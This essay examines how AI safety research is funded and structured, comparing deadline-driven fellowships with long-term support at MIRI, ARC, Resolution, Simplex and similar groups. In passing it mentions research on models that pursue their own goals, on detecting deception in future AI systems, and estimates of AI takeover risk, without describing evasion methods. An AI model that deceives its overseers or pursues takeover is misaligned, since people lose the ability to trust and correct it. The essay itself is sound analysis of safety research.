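Wentworth accepts that a first step need not attack the hard problem directly. He complains that even the most popular work is poor. He asks whether a result would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and other things had changed unpredictably. Researchers often tell him that their work could be a useful part of a bigger solution. He answers that fitting into a solution nobody has yet described is itself difficult, and that they have not tried to do it.

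He makes an exception for interpretability, which he thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. A critic with similar views expects the field to solve alignment eventually by working through one tractable problem after another, but far too slowly. Nanda's team treats the shortage of time as a reason to get feedback within weeks, while these critics treat it as a reason not to rely on many small results adding up. Neither side can yet show how quickly small results add up.

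### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, is the closest AI safety has to a test of long-term research with few outside deadlines. It worked on the theory of intelligent agents well before most of today's fellowships existed. In 2017 it also began a largely private programme to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Its funding was steady. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, it raised about $6.4 million in 2020, spent slightly over $7.4 million and saw no need for a winter fundraiser.

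MIRI published a good deal of theory alongside the private work. Its researchers developed Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when every hypothesis under consideration may be false. MIRI also lists "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. A decision theory paper that two authors presented at a workshop in 2017 later went to a philosophy journal after light editing.

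The private programme did worse. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. MIRI kept some people working on it and continued other research. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that it expected to prioritise policy and communications over research.

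People draw opposite lessons from this. One commenter on Wentworth's essay calls the theoretical research a castle in the clouds and thinks the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. A theorist whom MIRI had supported replies that MIRI made important progress but listened too little to outsiders, neglected earlier research and was badly organised. In the theorist's view, MIRI's pessimism wrongly persuaded many people that the whole approach was doomed. Ngo regrets that younger researchers may abandon the attempt to understand intelligence without ever knowing what that attempt was.

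MIRI also worked on convenient problems, even though it was free from deadlines. The reviewer who defended tractability suspects that it concentrated on decision theory partly because that was the problem it could best hire people for.

MIRI's 2017 programme is weak evidence about deadlines because it also lacked other things. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders could neither correct it nor judge how often it had been put to a real test. The problem may also have been too hard for any group, on any schedule. Defenders of deadlines can fairly conclude only that time, money and talent were not enough.

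MIRI stopped its 2017 programme after about three years, without a funder telling it to. Soares gave the expected arrival of human-level AI as part of the reason, writing that the field "is working under a deadline". MIRI also says that in 2020, when many of its researchers moved to quieter places where they lived and worked together, they got feedback faster, put more effort into experiments that could settle disagreements, and changed direction more often. They counted dropping the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes.

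### Deadline, deliverable and evidence

Research can have a deadline, a deliverable or contact with evidence without having the other two, though the usual defence of deadlines groups the three together. A deadline is a date, and a deliverable is something other people can inspect, such as a paper, a tool or a proof. Contact with evidence means doing something whose result could show that the researcher is wrong.

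| Research | Date set by others | Deliverable | Test that could show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against small image changes | Conference deadlines | Papers with scores | Often too weak until other teams attacked harder |
| Google DeepMind's early sparse autoencoder work | None the team blames | Better scores | Weak on whether the method was useful |
| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model's release | An assessment of the model | Strong enough to expose a false 0% |
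| Gao's circuits | None mentioned | Circuits and papers | Strict, with stricter ones available |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Few | Little in public | Mostly hidden from outsiders |

The image defences had deadlines and deliverables, but other researchers exposed their inflated scores. They could do this because the defences were public and made definite claims. Deliverables seem to help mainly by letting people with less at stake test the claims. But they can also discourage stricter tests. Gao explains that every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests, so the field advances by passing gradually stricter ones. A circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an earlier one, which makes the paper unappealing to write. A researcher who needs a publication therefore has a reason to keep using the easier test.

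The case for deadlines alone is weaker, especially now that the Ariely and Wertenbroch experiment no longer counts as evidence. A deadline can make researchers stop and look at evidence they already have, though it can't show that an idea is wrong. Stopping matters because a researcher absorbed in a problem can always find one more thing to try. Google DeepMind's two-week limit serves this purpose without putting anybody's job at risk. In line with Manso's model, a fellowship could do the same by keeping its midway review but not using it to decide who gets an extension. Reviewers would ask only what the fellow tested, what they expected and what they now believe.

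Deadlines work less well for problems on which no experiment is yet possible. A precise definition or a proof can replace the experiment, since other people can look for a counterexample. MIRI values new conceptual frameworks partly because progress often stalls when researchers lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. A researcher could reasonably promise to produce a definition by June, but not to solve the problem by then.

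Google DeepMind usually advises waiting for more capable models when even the best proxies for a problem are very poor. For example, it considers detecting deception in future systems that reason in lists of numbers instead of words extremely important, but too uncertain to study productively now. A commenter suggested an exception for researchers who can explain why no good task exists and why the problem is still worth pursuing. The reply called this reasonable but "a high bar". Waiting is sensible if better evidence arrives in time, but the first models that could provide it may also be the first dangerous ones.

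## Institutions built to protect long projects

MIRI gave its researchers years of support and few outside deadlines, and its main programme still failed. An institution protecting a long project therefore has to provide time and also decide who checks the work, what they look for, and what happens to people whose first attempt fails.

### A permanent laboratory and a five-year organisation

Britain's Medical Research Council has funded the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, and the small unit it grew from, since 1947. Two of its scientists, Max Perutz and Richard Henderson, won Nobel Prizes after each spent many years on the structure of a single protein. Perutz began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937. It took him until 1953 to find a workable way to get its structure from X-ray images, and until 1959 to produce a first rough structure. Henderson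 helped to publish a blurred structure of a membrane protein in 1975 and took another 15 years to resolve its atoms.

Both faced criticism from inside the laboratory. In 1951 Francis Crick, then a student in Perutz's unit, gave a seminar arguing that nearly all of his colleagues' methods for finding protein structures were hopeless. The exception was roughly the method that Perutz got to work two years later. Perutz could tolerate the criticism because his job did not depend on the methods Crick attacked. But these examples cannot show how often such patience produces results, because they are the laboratory's famous successes and nobody tells the story of a twenty-year project that came to nothing.

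A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a time-limited non-profit in which one coordinated team works toward one technical goal, usually a tool or dataset that other scientists can use. MIT traces the idea to researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory who were mostly working on maps of the brain. Convergent Research, which launches FROs, has raised almost $400 million since 2021 for almost a dozen of them, an average of roughly $35 million each. One of them, EvE Bio, looks for unintended effects of existing drugs that might give them new uses. In April, Convergent Research and ARIA announced two more in Britain, one of which will map connections in living brains (Convergent Research, 2026).

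Focused research organizations (FROs) have many deadlines. According to UIDP, a network that links universities and companies, they run like start-ups, with clear deliverables and regular progress reviews. Their members share a single research question, so they have less need to publish separate papers. UIDP also notes that a fixed term of, say, five years is too short for some projects and makes it hard for scientists to plan a career. By year four, many of the staff will presumably be looking for their next job, so they will again face the career pressure that the long term was meant to remove.

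The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, contrasts focused research organizations (FROs) with open-ended institutes, which gather talented people around a broad problem and hope for discoveries. In AI safety, an FRO would suit a well-specified goal, such as building a large public collection of models with known hidden faults. It would be much less suited to a question like "what would it mean for a model to deceive?", because nobody could specify what the organization should deliver.

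There is little evidence on whether FROs outperform ordinary laboratories. Adam Marblestone, who leads Convergent, says in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* that FROs have made scientists more ambitious, but he is not a neutral judge. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study of the model last December, in partnership with Convergent's British arm.

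### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, does unusually theoretical work. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 for general support, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records another $1.25 million over two years. General support funds an organisation rather than a specified project, so ARC could change its plans without asking to amend a contract.

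ARC did change the problems it worked on. It first became known for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gets stuck on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a physicist's account of a two-week visit in late 2025. He had found the idea of eliciting latent knowledge sensible but could not see what experiments it implied. At ARC, he found people arguing at whiteboards over "astonishingly concrete" problems in combinatorics.

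Those problems come from a question about rare failures. Suppose evaluators test a model on a million random inputs and see no catastrophe. They can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below about three in a million, but at that rate the model could still fail 3,000 times in a billion requests. Confirming a far lower rate would take more tests than anyone could run. If researchers understood the model well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance below one in ten billion, they could put the overall risk below 1 in 10³⁰ without ever seeing a failure.

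The working conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), called the matching sampling principle, is that anything people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure. In an earlier attempt on small language models, ARC's methods beat simple random testing but lost to more sophisticated testing that did not look inside the model, according to *Low probability estimation*. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. Mike Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, reports in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network more efficiently than sampling does.

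A network with random weights has learned nothing and so cannot deceive anyone, which makes it as artificial a proxy as any in a ten-week project. ARC chose this tractable version of its problem even without deadlines. Winer openly acknowledges that the proxy leaves out learned structure, and that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of it. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag", and he calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC's own researchers have named the result that should make them lose confidence, which comes close to meeting the earlier test for a stepping stone.

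ARC took about four years to reach its present principle, which is longer than almost any safety grant for a single project lasts. A funder who demanded results after one year might have ended the work before it became concrete, or might have made it concrete sooner. ARC's history is consistent with both possibilities. Its researchers publish papers and give talks along the way, and the visitor compared ARC to a university computer science group, with regular meetings about whatever is holding a project up.

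### Timaeus and Resolution

Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to the way a network's structure develops during training. It began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and little more than a year later it had eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. By then it had tested the theory on real networks and scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. A theory group can evidently survive on short-term funding if its ideas produce measurable results early. Timaeus's research head, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured mathematics post to do this work, although the usual advice is to get tenure first.

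In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to form a larger non-profit, Resolution, originally called Sequent. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The founders say they merged partly because Timaeus's approach might show when to intervene during a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope that research on overseeing AI systems will identify the target behaviour.

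The members of the UK AISI team that ran the milestone-based Alignment Project now work under very different terms. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Neither condition involves papers or benchmark scores, so researchers have little to gain from splitting a result into several papers to satisfy the funder. The hiring condition does give managers a reason to hire quickly.

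Resolution plans to publish openly and fast unless a result could be misused. A few research directors will choose their own teams' problems and report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist. One team will continue MIRI's theoretical tradition with projects on concepts, trust and game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen writes that the team's members want both curiosity and concern about extinction to guide them, because without curiosity "it's easy to slip away from the deep confusions" that they ultimately need to resolve.

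### Simplex

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to develop a theory of how neural networks represent the world. Early on, Shai reported only $30,000 in advance commitments while waiting for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to decide on a larger grant. The group's researchers are now employees of the Astera Institute, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion, according to Simplex's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026).

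Simplex's first result came from a network trained to predict symbols from a simple source with hidden states. An ideal predictor would update its probability for each state after every symbol. With three states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal predictor visits can form a fractal. Simplex found the same shape in the network's internal activity. Later work extended the theory to sources that such triangles describe poorly, and showed that networks split the information they represent into separate parts. Simplex now wants to find these structures in real language models, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance, and eventually in brains.

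In its job advertisement, Simplex asks senior applicants to distinguish problems that matter from those that are "merely publishable". The endowment makes this easier to ask for because Simplex does not have to impress a new funder every year, though its work must still fit the priorities of its host, Astera. In *AI Safety*, Astera calls Simplex its largest safety effort, but Astera also wants to build human-level AI itself. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion to that goal over the coming decade.

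### Iliad and other routes into long work

Wentworth praised ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a gathering of people who could see ways into the hard problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he also proposed that newly recruited physicists form a mostly separate community with its own venues, so that they would not absorb the existing field's preference for easy problems. Such a community would also hear less from people who think its hard problems are the wrong ones. One reviewer of the essay pointed out that people at ILIAD were divided over it.

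The organisation behind the conference now runs fellowships as short as those Wentworth's argument concerns. Iliad (2026) announced three extra cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks in applied mathematics for alignment, arguing that "Timelines are short" and people should enter the field sooner. Iliad's *Announcing* lists a regular three-month autumn term and a three-week taught introduction. People who want to continue generally need money from elsewhere. Iliad's *PIBBSS research residency 2026* offers residents help writing proposals for another 6 to 24 months of funding.

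A few newer arrangements last longer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes top-up funding of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, but only for scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants. Vanessa Kosoy's group, which studies the mathematics of learning and alignment, split from its host non-profit, ALTER, in 2025 to become a separate organisation with new funding (ALTER, 2025). A group member presented a paper that year at COLT, a conference on learning theory, so even this kind of work can produce conference papers along the way.

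### How the designs differ

| Design | Length of support | What counts for continued support | Who judges | Early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes appointment | Five years | The scientist's record | Eminent scientists | Lenient first review, two years to wind down |
| Laboratory of Molecular Biology | Open-ended for permanent staff | Scientific quality | Research council and outside scientists | Tolerated for many years in some cases |
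| Focused research organisation | Often five years | Agreed deliverables | Leaders and funders | Plans can change, but the end date stays |
| ARC | A job, after a ten-week trial | Fit, then progress on a shared agenda | Colleagues and research leads | Has changed agenda and continued |
| Resolution | $108 million base | Hiring and computing needs, for $52 million more | Research directors, one outside funder | Expects that some or all bets could fail |
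| Simplex | Jobs at an endowed institute | Fit with the institute's aims | Simplex's leaders and Astera | An internal team looks for it |
| Iliad fellowship | 11–14 weeks | A new application, usually elsewhere | Outside funders or employers | Little time to recover |

None of the three AI safety organisations in the table appears to set researchers a publication deadline. How long a researcher can go without publishing probably depends on the patience of a research lead who sees the work every week. Gross and Bergstrom's model supports such close observation. But a research lead usually believes in the agenda already and may be slow to notice that it has stopped working.

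### What long support costs

On a fixed budget, longer support funds fewer people. Twelve years of researcher funding could support 48 people for three months each or four people for three years each. If one newcomer in ten could solve some hard problem given three years, and none could in three months, the short grants would not solve it, while the four long ones would have a 34% chance of producing at least one solution.

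A third option, at the same cost, is to fund 15 people for three months, then keep three of them for another two years and nine months. This beats choosing four people at random if each of those three has more than a 13% chance of success, so the trial only has to be slightly informative. ARC hires in a similar way, starting with a ten-week visiting researcher position that can lead to a permanent job. The length of the first term matters less here than what follows it and how the funder chooses. If the funder kept the people with the most presentable results, those three could easily be less likely to succeed than people chosen at random.

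Large organisations also compete with small ones for the same few experienced people. Resolution's founders acknowledge this, and did not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring. They admit this could reduce opportunities for newcomers just when new ideas are becoming more valuable, and they ask for proposals for postdoc-like posts. Gillen's team does intend to hire interns and junior researchers later. Resolution also has a small budget to fund outside groups.

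Resolution's reliance on a single funder so far, Coefficient Giving, is a further risk. They agreed the grant within six weeks of first talking, which saved applicants months of proposal writing. But if the foundation changed its mind, several lines of research could end at once, whereas 60 small grants from different sources would rarely all end together.

### Long support with frequent criticism

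Drift is hardest to catch in work that outsiders never see, as MIRI's private programme showed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened its work to outside scrutiny in two ways. It directs readers of its website to a series of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former employee, examines obstacles to its plan, and it has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. The contest can quickly show whether ARC's methods are as good as ARC thinks, but not whether random networks are a useful place to start. Its scoring could even draw more people into that version of the problem. Of the two, only criticism like Matolcsi's addresses the choice of problem.

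Simplex has a team whose job is to find cases where its theory fails. Crick played a similar role in Cambridge, but Simplex has made it part of the organisation. The team's members work for the same employer as the people they criticise, so they are likely to be better at finding where the theory fails than at asking whether anybody needs it. An outside reviewer with no power over salaries could assess every few months whether the theory is needed and publish the answer. This would keep feedback separate from reward, as Manso's model implies it should be.

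Resolution relies partly on having researchers work closely together. Its founders argue that if superintelligence is a few years away and separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, the field will get very few rounds of exchange. Three years would allow six, compared with about 150 for colleagues who talk weekly. The founders also want to check theory and experiment against each other, which matters more once AI systems produce most of the results.

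### Whether long human projects still make sense

Resolution's founders cite AI's refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, as a sign of how fast AI is improving at research. A funder might reasonably ask why they should pay a person for five years to do what AI may soon do in days.

The founders answer that the conjecture was already clearly stated. Research also requires people to decide which theorems are worth proving, and they suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Suppose researchers spend three years finding the right question and two years on proofs and experiments. If AI cuts the proofs and experiments to two months, the project still takes more than three years. Quick tests may shorten the search for a question by exposing bad ones sooner, which is one reason Resolution is investing heavily in automation.

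Automation also produces many wrong results. Suppose AI systems generate 1,000 promising claims about alignment, of which 50 are true. If an experiment lets through every true claim and a fifth of the false ones, 240 remain, and about one in five of those is true. If those 240 then go through a theoretical check that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 88 remain, and more than half are true. Resolution's founders warn that their theories are simplified, so even a formal proof will leave doubt about a real system. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

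Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, makes a different case in *Returning to ARC*. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years to find a replacement, while giving most of their attention to immediate threats. AI systems will help, but their conceptual work may still look better than it is, and people may not be able to check unfamiliar ideas quickly enough to use them. On this view, someone has to do the slow thinking before the emergency. Meanwhile, ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

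He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks its work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He also sees a very good chance that existing methods could work in principle but developers will apply them badly, which he accepts is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. In that case, a researcher would do more good by improving current safeguards than by preparing their replacement.

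Gillen thinks his team's theory, like most safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks work to delay or stop the race to build it above technical research. He continues because the knowledge will be needed if there is more time, and he is unsure how much AI will speed up the research. Iliad also expects short timelines and concludes that newcomers should start sooner.

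All of these people agree that human researchers are still worth funding, which is not surprising because they run or belong to organisations that depend on the answer. At least part of Christiano's case is easy to check. Because ARC's bet is now specific, he thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC's researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is sooner than a Hughes investigator would face a first review.
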